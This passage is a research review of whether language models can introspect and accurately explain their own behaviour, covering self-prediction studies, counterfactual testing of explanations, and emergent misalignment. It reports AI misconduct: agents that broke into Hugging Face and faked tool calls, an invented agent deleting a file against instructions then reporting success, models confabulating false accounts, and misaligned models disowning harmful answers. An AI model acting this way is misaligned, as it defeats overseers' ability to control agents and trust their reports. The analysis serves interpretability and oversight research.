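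Guo and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside the model. They copied internal states from one question into another, position by position, and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and how much it shifted the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanations thus seem to depend on the same computation that produces the answer, much as Binder's self-simulation account proposes. It is still not fully clear when this happens, because a test with different learning rates gave evidence that similarity between labels and current behavior is not the full explanation.

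### Access or similarity

A model could predict its own behavior better than an outsider can without any special access, because it resembles itself more closely than any other model does. Suppose Llama and GPT-4o both answer questions about Llama by working out what they themselves would do. GPT-4o would be right only where the two behave alike. Binder's set-up may have encouraged the outsider to do this, because its training prompts also asked what "you" would reply, although the correct answers described another model. The researchers expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this wording.

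The best evidence for the similarity objection comes from a third task of Li, Guo and colleagues. They took directions in the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and trained several models to describe the text that activates each direction. A direction activated by "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, might stand for city names. The models doing the describing receive the direction itself as part of their input. Each description gets two scores out of 100. The first is another model's rating of how closely it matches a reference description, and the second is how well it predicts the strength of Llama's actual states on ordinary text.

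| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match to reference description | Prediction on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |

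The model's close relatives explained it about as well as it explained itself. When the model to be explained was Google's Gemma 2 9B, its chat version scored 57.1 on the first measure and the model itself scored 43.5. The researchers count the relatives' success as support for privileged access, and conclude that similarity between the internal states of explainer and target predicts how well the explainer does. But it is hard to call this access privileged if a predecessor has it to the same degree.

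Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, attribute the advantage to architecture. A model already computes with its own kind of internal states, whereas another model has to learn to translate them. Results from the two versions of Llama 3.1 70B fit this explanation. Their internal states differ in size from the smaller model's, so they need a layer that translates between the two, and pre-training this layer brought the larger model close to the smaller one on the first score. This explanation applies only to tasks that pass internal states to the explainer. The question about hints is ordinary text, and Qwen still beat Llama there by 25 points. Similarity could explain that gap, since Qwen can work out its own answer to the question without the hint.

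Two experiments indicate that similarity between models is only part of the explanation. An earlier version of a model is about as similar to it as another model can be, yet GPT-4o's predictions moved toward its new behavior after it was fine-tuned on Claude's replies. Likewise, the explanations in Guo and colleagues' study followed the current model where it differed from the one that had supplied the labels. So the reports depend on what the current weights do, not only on what the training examples taught. One would expect this if a model answers by running part of its own computation. In that case, a model with slightly different weights would do nearly as well, and an exact copy would do equally well.

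Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives Binder's models privileged access, but deny that this is introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require a model to represent its own states as states, and a model can compute a reply and read off its second letter without doing so. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants a correct answer about the model.

### What the outsider may observe

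A model's advantage over an outsider can disappear when the outsider gets more information, or when the outsider turns out to need very little. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which researchers computed labels from a model's internal states, showed the model sentences with their labels, and had it label new ones. The model's success seemed to show that it had access to its own states. But a simple classifier that saw only the words of each sentence, before the model had processed them in context, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues computed labels that depended on the model's states but not on the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to about that of always choosing the more common label.

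They found the same with labels for whether a model relies on its own knowledge or on a false statement in its context. Llama 3 70B had predicted such labels with 46 percent accuracy. A classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", instead of the full statement reached 50 percent. Lindsey's experiments avoid this problem by changing the model's internal states directly, though Singh and colleagues dispute on other grounds that the experiments show self-monitoring.

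At the other extreme, an outsider could observe the model's behavior without limit. In an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo to buy. The researchers drew random weights for five attributes for each person and trained the models on 5,000 choices based on those weights, without stating them. When asked in new conversations how much each attribute counted, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Versions without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want from a condo did not help.

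By the self-against-other test, this is a clear advantage over an outsider who can see only one conversation. But an outsider who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights with ordinary statistics, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. The same model can therefore have privileged access relative to one observer but not another. The experiment also tested stable preferences, so it doesn't show whether a model can explain a particular choice.

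Under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, the outsider's method must not use more computation than the model's own. Fitting weights to thousands of choices takes far more computation than asking one question, so Plunkett's models keep their advantage if an outsider has no other way to find out. Binder's models may not keep theirs, because an outsider who wants the second character of a one-word reply can run the model on the prompt and look, which takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict it. The self-access paper still cites Binder's result as evidence of privileged access, presumably because Binder's experiment compares the model with other models and not with a user who can run it. Binder and colleagues say their tasks have no practical use because a user can run the model instead.

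Self-prediction would save the most effort on long replies and agent sessions, which take a lot of work to rerun, but these are also the cases with the least evidence that it works. The models Binder tested could not predict the length of their own replies. On Blandfort and Pawar's two evaluations of agents following company policy, models that had seen only the opening of a task predicted their own behavior with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted that behavior about equally well on one evaluation and twice as well on the other.

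## Whether explanations of past answers are more than a reading of the text

Users ask a model to explain its last answer more often than to predict its next one. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the answer. The model could base it on whatever led to the answer, or it could read the question and the answer and supply a likely reason, as any reader could. As in the miso example, the explanation comes from a separate computation, so it is not guaranteed to draw on the original one.

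Eftekharizadeh tested whether models' explanations name a known cause of their answers. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The sentence made three of the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, and the smallest about 30 points more likely. When asked in a new turn why they had chosen it, Qwen3-8B credited the expert in 6.4 percent of its explanations and the other three models in at most 1.8 percent. The explanations were cut off after 48 tokens, and a search found seven that ended just before naming the expert, so longer explanations might have named the expert a little more often.

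### Reasons an onlooker would guess

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes something similar in people. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain a choice often rely on general ideas about what causes such choices rather than on memory of how they chose. The reasons they give therefore tend to match what an onlooker would guess. Onlookers often guess correctly, so a correct reason is not by itself evidence of inside knowledge.

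In psychology, confabulation is a fluent, sincere but false account given by someone who has no access to the real cause. Researchers also apply the word to language models, although it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a model.

A model's explanation should therefore be checked both for whether it is true and for whether an outside reader would have given the same one. In the experiment with the expert, the models did worse than a good outside reader, because anyone who read the prompt could have suspected that the expert influenced the answer.

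### How to score an explanation

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers test what the explanation implies. Suppose a model says it named miso because the user had mentioned soup. In a counterfactual rerun, a researcher deletes the mention of soup, samples 30 new answers and compares the share that name miso with the share in 30 answers to the original prompt. If the shares are about equal, the mention of soup had little effect. The test requires many samples because a single new answer could differ by chance.

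Counterfactual simulatability scores an explanation by how well it helps a reader predict the model's behavior. The reader guesses how the model will answer a changed question, with and without the explanation, and the explanation scores well if it improves the guesses. An explanation can do this by correctly describing the model's general habits, even if the model inferred those habits and used nothing from the episode it was explaining.

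### Explanations of routine judgments

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied prediction-based scoring to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made two-way judgments about short descriptions from public datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave a company, or which group of pedestrians a car should spare. The researchers paired each description with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure, for a total of 7,000 pairs.

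Five other models then predicted how the tested model would judge the changed description. They made one prediction knowing only its original answer and another after also reading its explanation. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

Acc_with and Acc_without are the predictors' accuracies with and without the explanation. If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without it and 80 percent with it, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33 percent, so the explanation removed a third of their errors. A useless explanation scores zero, and a misleading one scores below zero.

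Every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11.0 and 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. The average NSG across models was 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas and 42.8 percent on diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. But a predictor that knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 91.0 percent, compared with the measured 34.9 percent.

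Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Any sensible explanation of why a patient might be ill could help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three best models of each family.

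| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, explanations by other families | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations consistently helped predictors more than substitutes did, even when the substitutes came from a stronger model. But the advantage was small, with substitutes providing 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. If predictors were right 70 percent of the time without any explanation, those given the model's own explanation would get about one more prediction in a hundred right than those given a substitute.

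Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. They acknowledge that some of it may come from hidden reasoning, which the model could use when it explained itself but the substitute's author could not. The Gemma models write no hidden reasoning and still had an advantage, though the smallest of the five.

The swap result is evidence that models know something about their dispositions, but not that they recall an episode. Two models can both diagnose heart disease, one mainly because of the patient's age and the other because of chest pain. The substituted explanation then gives the other model's criteria, while a model that knows only its own general habits can give the right ones. A fresh instance would have the same habits. The researchers also randomly varied whether the model explained itself before or after answering, so some of the explanations were not post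 hoc.

### Explanations of surprising behavior

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behavior that looked odd to begin with. They built a pipeline called CHIVE, which finds such behavior and looks for its cause in four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of them.
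3. An agent running on the same model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, samples 30 new answers each time and compares the rates.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the best-supported cases.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the code returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the mistake.

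The researchers turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the model shows a given behavior by at least 30 points". They called a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. An outside reader received the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, the reader could also use one of three tools that translate the target model's internal states into words. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. AUROC is the probability that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one.

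| What the reader could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Also a model that answers questions about the states | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Also a model that describes each state in words | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Also a list of labeled features in each state | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any reader overall, and two made Gemini do worse. The tools changed some answers, but they misled the reader about as often as they helped. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default value in the instructions for an unrelated tool. The reader with only the transcript noticed this, but the descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers.

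The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The internal states may still contain the causal relationship, since Karvonen and colleagues tested only three ways of reading them.

### Training models on the reruns

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to judge such claims about themselves when asked a follow-up question after answering. Both models improved greatly, even on kinds of prompts they weren't trained on. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts without any training on these models. On a larger set that included claims with vaguer causes, they scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus.

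To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then trained both on the same number of claims about Llama. Both times, the other model did as well on new claims as the model the claims were about. With the same two models, Li, Guo and colleagues had found that Qwen was clearly better than Llama at a narrower task, telling whether a hint had changed Qwen's answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model must first learn its general tendencies from the examples, which takes longer when the behavior is more varied.

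Explanations in the target models' own words did worse. Five models of different strengths tried to judge the claims using these explanations. Explanations from untrained targets helped none of the five. After the targets were trained on CHIVE's reports, their explanations helped the weaker models but misled the stronger ones, because the targets confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

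The researchers also asked models to explain answers that agreed with a cue in the prompt. The cue was either the user's opinion on a moral question or a pointer to one option of an exam question. The researchers reran the prompts without the cue to see when it had affected the answer. The table shows how often each explainer named the cue as the reason for an answer by Qwen3.5-397B.

| Explainer | Opinion, when it mattered | Opinion, when it did not | Exam cue, when it mattered | Exam cue, when it did not |
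|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained on CHIVE's reports | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the transcript | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

On the moral questions, Opus behaved like the onlooker in Nisbett and Wilson. It always attributed its answers to the user's opinion, so its explanations were correct when the opinion had mattered and wrong when it had not. The trained Qwen model could partly tell these cases apart. This is the study's best result for self-explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues did not train a second model to explain Qwen's answers, so the training data alone may account for it. Qwen3-8B did not benefit from the same training.

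### Why the two studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues report that ordinary explanations help a reader, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they do not, and suggest that the difference may lie in the tasks. A description of a patient consists of a few named features, and a model can list the ones it weighed, so a reader can apply the same rule to the next patient. The causes that CHIVE identifies, such as the names of two parameters, are seldom reasons anyone would offer. CHIVE also keeps only behavior that its screening model flags as unexpected, which probably excludes many cases where the obvious reason is correct.

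The readers also started with different information. Mayne's predictors saw only the model's verdict before they received the explanation, so almost any account of its criteria was new to them. Karvonen's readers already had the full response, which often contains clues to its causes. Some were much stronger models, which had less to gain from an explanation.

The disagreement about privileged access comes partly from differences in method. Mayne's substitute explanations drew on no information about the tested model beyond its answer to that one question. Karvonen's outsider had learned from nearly 24,000 examples of the target's behavior. A model that knows its own habits would do better than the uninformed outsider and about as well as the informed one, which is what the two studies found. Karvonen's test would also have had difficulty detecting an advantage as small as the one Mayne found,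 because it used only about 1,400 to 1,500 claims per target.

The outside models in Binder's study were trained on the target's behavior but still did worse than the target, as did the outside model in the study by Li, Guo and colleagues. The questions in both studies concerned a one-word reply or the effect of one planted hint. A model can probably answer such questions by rerunning part of its own computation, but this is harder for a mistake that depends on details of a long prompt.

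### Explaining the wrong cause

One of CHIVE's cases closely resembles that of the shoppers and their stockings. Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning switched on, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in 4 of 30 answers. Qwen wrote this reasoning before its answer, so an explanation written before a choice can also give the wrong cause.

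A model can also be wrong about what it was asked to do. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the internal states of six open reasoning models so that they treated a different topic as the one the user had requested. The text of the conversation stayed the same. For example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone wrote one about a quark. When asked to quote the request, the models named the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic.

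Warnings barely helped. Even when the prompt repeated the true topic, the four models whose poems Ou scored dropped the false topic completely in only 3 percent of cases. They often explained the contradiction by inventing a story in which the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. One model reasoned that users "probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", although the user had asked for blockchain and never mentioned mitochondria. Such stories appeared in 8 percent of one model's reasoning after a vague warning and in 46 percent after a warning that named the true topic. In the other cases, that model kept to the false topic without a story.

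Anyone with the transcript could see that the user had asked about a cellphone, but the altered model relied on its altered internal states and described the request incorrectly. Access to internal states makes a model's account more reliable only if those states are accurate. Ou grants that the model may have faithfully reported its representation of the request, and the only error may have been in that representation. The models were also fairly small, and no ordinary conversation alters internal states in this way. Still, the result shows that models can produce a plausible history to fit a false premise without any sign that they are guessing.

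Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, collected models' explanations of ordinary mistakes. Six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and tried to match them to their authors, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. When Lee gave no background, three of the six models assigned the boy's answer, the most formal one, to one of the adults more than 80 percent of the time. After 603 of the sessions, Lee revealed the true authors and asked the model what had led to its guesses.

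DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 and began 108 by thanking the user. But when it saw the texts without any background, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models (23 percent, compared with 33 for guessing) and the highest average confidence (88 percent). Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses itself does not correspond to how well it judges.

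That conclusion rests on three texts and on word counts, and models that make few mistakes have fewer to apologize for. GPT-4o was nearly as inaccurate as DeepSeek but used the word in only 2 of 114 explanations. A more basic problem is that Lee did not test what caused the guesses. By the time a model explained itself, it had seen both its guess and the truth, and anyone with that information could have suggested a stereotype. In one useful rerun, Lee introduced the texts as answers from a community-college biology final, and Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 percent. An accurate explanation of the additional mistakes should mention the college, but the word counts do not record whether any did.

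### Why transcripts cannot settle the question

A rerun can show that an explanation names the wrong cause, but not how the model produced the explanation. Eftekharizadeh points out that an explanation that leaves out the expert is equally consistent with two possibilities: the model wrote it without using any information about the expert's influence, or that information shaped the wording without appearing in it. An explanation that names the expert is no more conclusive, because any reader can find the expert in the prompt. Telling these possibilities apart requires examining the model's computation.

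Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the internal states of the four models while they explained their answers. The important question is how much of the effect of changing these states depends on which option the expert had named. Finding the expert's choice in the states is not enough, because the model has just read the sentence that states it. A different explanation after the change is not enough either, since almost any change to the states would have some effect.

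In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied parts of the model's computation from the run where it chose an answer into the later run where it explained that answer. This shifted the model's prediction of the explanation's first word by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice. Copying from a run where the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so the effect depended very little on which option the expert had named.

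In another test, he found the direction in the internal states that encodes the expert's choice and removed it. The largest effect, in Llama 3.2 3B, was 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the expert's choice. As a control, he repeated the procedure with the options scrambled, which should have left nothing specific to the expert, but this still reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Removing a random direction of similar shape had a clearly smaller effect, so the test would have looked successful if the random direction had been the only control.

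The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one of the test's measures. But the edit to its states was about three times as large as the scrambled control and about twelve times as large as the random one, which could explain the difference. For the first three models, Eftekharizadeh concludes that a causal link between the original decision and the explanation is "not established". He does not rule out a link, because the explanation could draw on the decision through parts of the model he did not test.

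## Asking a fresh instance to explain an earlier transcript

People often ask a model about its behavior after the conversation is over. For example, a developer might paste the log of an agent that did something wrong into a new conversation with the same model and ask why it did that, but the new instance has no memory of the episode.

In an invented example, a user tells a coding agent to tidy a project folder without deleting anything. The agent reads in a README that files ending in ".old" are safe to remove. Forty steps later, it deletes a file called budget.old and reports that the folder is tidy. The next week, a developer pastes the log into a new conversation and asks, "Why did you delete budget.old?" The model replies that it treated the README as permission, gave that more weight than the user's instruction, and should have asked first.

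The answer sounds right and may be right. But anyone who noticed the README line could have written it.

### What the fresh instance receives

The developer has put the whole log into a user message, so the agent's commands reach the model as quoted text. A program could instead rebuild the conversation with the agent's messages in assistant turns. That would restore the labels, but the model might then judge the deletion too leniently. Khullar and colleagues found that models were too lenient when they rated their own actions in assistant turns.

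Either way, the log may leave out information that affected what the agent did. The table lists four such gaps and, for each, an explanation it could hide.

| Missing from the log | Explanation the gap could hide |
|---|---|
| The agent's hidden reasoning | The agent considered the user's instruction and set it aside |
| The point at which software condensed the session | The instruction was no longer in the agent's context |
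| The system prompt and tool descriptions | An operator's rule told the agent to free up disk space |
| Other runs of the same task | The agent deletes such files nearly every time, or almost never |

A condensed session is the easiest case to overlook because a log written for people often shows every message. The developer and the fresh instance then both see an instruction that may no longer have been in the agent's context.

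Gaps like these are common in reports of real incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that such reports rely largely on public data, which usually lacks items such as an agent's written reasoning. Investigators had much better material after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Even so, METR found that most of the transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity. In about 7 percent, agents had faked some tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. The fakes METR found were small tests, but a fresh instance asked about such a passage would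 explain a command that never ran.

The question also gives a fresh instance information. For example, "Why did you delete budget.old?" implies that the deletion matters and that the model did it. The instance can combine these hints with the log and general knowledge of how agents go wrong, but an outside reader can do the same.

### The argument for trusting the answer

The case for trusting the answer depends on four premises:

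1. The fresh instance has the same weights as the run that deleted the file.
2. The same weights have the same dispositions.
3. The model can report its dispositions.
4. A model that knows its dispositions has insight into why it deleted this file.

The developer can check whether the weights are the same, but they may not be. Companies replace their models, and some products switch models partway through a session. The original model may also be unavailable. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted. METR could not query it, and according to OpenAI, neither could OpenAI's own researchers.

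A fresh instance has the same weights as the one that wrote the transcript, and so the same dispositions, but a disposition is a tendency to do something in a given context, and an interview is a different context from a long tool session. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and asked it "Who are you?" Its answers were largely normal until the researchers added an instruction to respond with a Python string, which brought out a disturbed self-description that an interviewer asking only in ordinary prose would have missed.

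The best evidence that models can report their dispositions comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-4o to have hidden preferences about condos and other purchases. The model never made a choice and reported its preferences in the same context, so it had to draw on its weights, as a fresh instance would. Training it on correct reports for half of the imaginary shoppers raised the correlation between reported and actual preferences for the other half from 0.54 to 0.74. But these were narrow preferences that fine-tuning had just instilled. Blandfort and Pawar found little such knowledge when they asked models about broad tendencies.

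Even perfect knowledge of a disposition wouldn't explain a particular act. Suppose the developer restores the folder and the agent's exact context, then runs the agent 30 times from just before the deletion. It deletes budget.old in 12 runs. Another 30 runs without the README line give 11 deletions, and 30 with the user's instruction repeated just before that step give 1. The README line made almost no difference, so the fresh instance gave the wrong reason, even though it had the same weights as the agent. Repeating the instruction nearly always prevented the deletion, which suggests that the instruction had lost its influence by that step. But the agent deleted the file in only 12 of the 30 runs with the original context, so chance also played a part, as it did in the choice of miso.

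### The argument that the answer is only an outsider's reading

The fresh instance's only record of the episode is the pasted text, which any other reader can also have. The skeptic therefore concludes that the instance knows nothing about the episode that another reader couldn't know.

Both premises are true if the other reader gets everything the fresh instance gets. The conclusion doesn't follow, because two readers of the same text can have different background information. If a transcript showed one of the shoppers from Plunkett and colleagues' experiment choosing a condo, the model would have relevant information that isn't in the text.

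The skeptic can still argue that any such advantage is too small to matter. For the deleted file, the relevant disposition is how much weight the model gives a README compared with a user's instruction. The model might know this about itself, but a reader familiar with coding agents could guess it almost as well. Mayne and colleagues found a similar advantage, with a model's own explanations helping predictors only slightly more than another model's did.

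Sharing the agent's weights can also be a disadvantage, as when a model checks its own code. If the agent misread the README, the fresh instance will probably misread it too. So the fresh instance's dispositions can help or mislead it, and only a test on the kind of act in question can show which effect is larger.

### What "its own" refers to

In the developer's question, "you" could mean the weights, the run that deleted the file, or the character the model presents in conversation.

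If "the model" means the weights, everything they have produced counts as the model's own, including stories told in a villain's voice. A question about the model's preferences may then have no single answer. Plunkett and colleagues gave each set of preferences to a named character, such as Macbeth choosing condos or Thor choosing refrigerators. One model held all 100 sets, so an interviewer had to name Macbeth to get his preferences.

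If "you" refers to the run, a fresh instance is never the one that acted. METR describes an agent that lost part of its activity when the software environment around it reset. It later found messages it had posted to other agents and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Another agent had the same task as an earlier one and chose a name to distinguish itself. In METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it called the earlier agent "my predecessor". The two agents probably ran on the same weights, but the later one treated the earlier one's notes as someone else's work.

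If "you" refers to a character, an act counts as the model's own when it fits the way the model currently presents itself. G.'s experiments with Llama point to this sense, because the default assistant mostly claimed as its own the summaries that sounded like it and rejected those the same weights had written as a pirate.

In the case of the deleted file, reruns can show whether a model with the same weights tends to delete such files. The record of the run, including any saved reasoning, is the place to check what happened. Interviewing a fresh instance most directly shows whether the assistant, as it now presents itself, regards the deletion as something it would do. Of the three, the interview is the least useful for finding the cause.

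### Models whose conduct and self-description disagree

A model's description of itself can differ greatly from its behavior. Some of the clearest examples come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, also behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that models' self-descriptions can also match their behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good versus evil. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to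 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79.

The models had no examples of their behavior in context, so this is evidence that models can describe their dispositions. But after corrective training, the trivia models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap was in the two smaller models, whose self-reports overstated how far they had recovered.

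Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and tested each version in three ways:

- They asked it 350 questions, ten times each, and counted a question as harmful if the worst of the ten answers was.
- They described one aligned and one misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.
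- They showed it its own answer beside an artificial alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. Guessing would pick its own answer half of the time.

| Fine-tuned on | Questions with a harmful answer | Picks the misaligned description | Picks its own harmful answers | Picks its own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 88–99% | Near or below 50% |
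| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | Mostly not | Mostly |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | Mostly not | Mostly |

The researchers call the models in the first row coherent and the other three inverted. The coherent models describe themselves as misaligned and claim their harmful answers as their own. The inverted models are often just as harmful, but they describe themselves as aligned and disown their harmful answers.

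Neither the coherent models nor the insecure-code model reliably recognize their own answers. The coherent models fail to claim many of their harmless answers, and the insecure-code model rejects most of its harmful ones. If harmful and harmless answers count equally, the insecure-code model picks its own about 56 percent of the time, little better than guessing. The models seem to choose the answer that fits their description of themselves, whoever wrote it.

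In Weckauff and colleagues' explanation of the coherent models, harmful training strengthens the traits of a malicious assistant, and the model then answers questions about itself as such an assistant would. This doesn't require access to its internal states. In a preliminary analysis, the direction in the internal states that tracks harmful behavior was nearly unrelated to the one that tracks self-assessment. If the two are separate, training could change the behavior and leave the self-description mostly unchanged, as it did in the inverted models.

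The two studies agree more than the labels "coherent" and "inverted" suggest. On the graded scales, the inverted models rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41, well above the untrained model's 0.04 and close to the 0.36 that Vaugrante and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code. This shift did not show up when the models had to choose between two descriptions. Whether a harmful model seems to admit anything can therefore depend on how an interviewer asks.

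Tagade and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment produces a stable evil character. They asked GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B "Who are you?" 100 times after harmful training. Most versions gave many different answers and often failed to name their own developer. In every case but one, harmful training also reduced the models' ability to pick out their own news summaries to about chance. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code lost this ability too, even though it still described itself normally in ordinary prose.

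This seems to conflict with the coherent models' success at claiming their harmful answers as their own, especially since both studies trained the same Qwen model on risky financial and bad medical advice. The results probably differ because an answer that recommends something dangerous fits a model that sees itself as misaligned, whereas an ordinary news summary doesn't reveal whether its author is harmful. If so, the coherent models judged authorship by an answer's content.

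Tagade and colleagues also found that training a model on random labels about its own authorship made later harmful training do more damage, while training on correct labels generally reduced the damage. In another experiment, a model trained on a misaligned model's self-descriptions became about as misaligned as one trained on the original harmful data, or more so. So anyone who collects interview answers from a misaligned model should keep them out of training data.

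### Whether the earlier run was playing a role

When a model does something harmful, investigators often want to know whether it meant to. The agent that deleted budget.old might have thought the folder was a test, or its system prompt might have told it to play a careless assistant. If the developer asks a fresh instance and it replies, "I assumed this was a test", that reply could have several causes.

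The log may contain a sign that the earlier run assumed it was being tested, such as a folder named "sandbox" or a line of reasoning that mentions a test. The fresh instance can point this out, but so can an outside reader. Without such a sign, the fresh instance has no record of what the run assumed. It can only say what it would probably have assumed itself, which is a guess about its own dispositions. The fine-tuned Qwen models also show how a model's current character can determine its reply. A model like the inverted ones would tend to call the harmful act out of character and a model like the coherent ones would tend to call it typical, but neither answer would be evidence about the earlier run.

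The idea of "only playing a role" is also less clear for a language model than for a person. Weckauff and colleagues use the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text and later training refines one of them into the assistant. On this account, the helpful assistant is also a role, and there may be no other self behind it that could disagree. Investigators can still ask which character acted and which features of the prompt brought it out.

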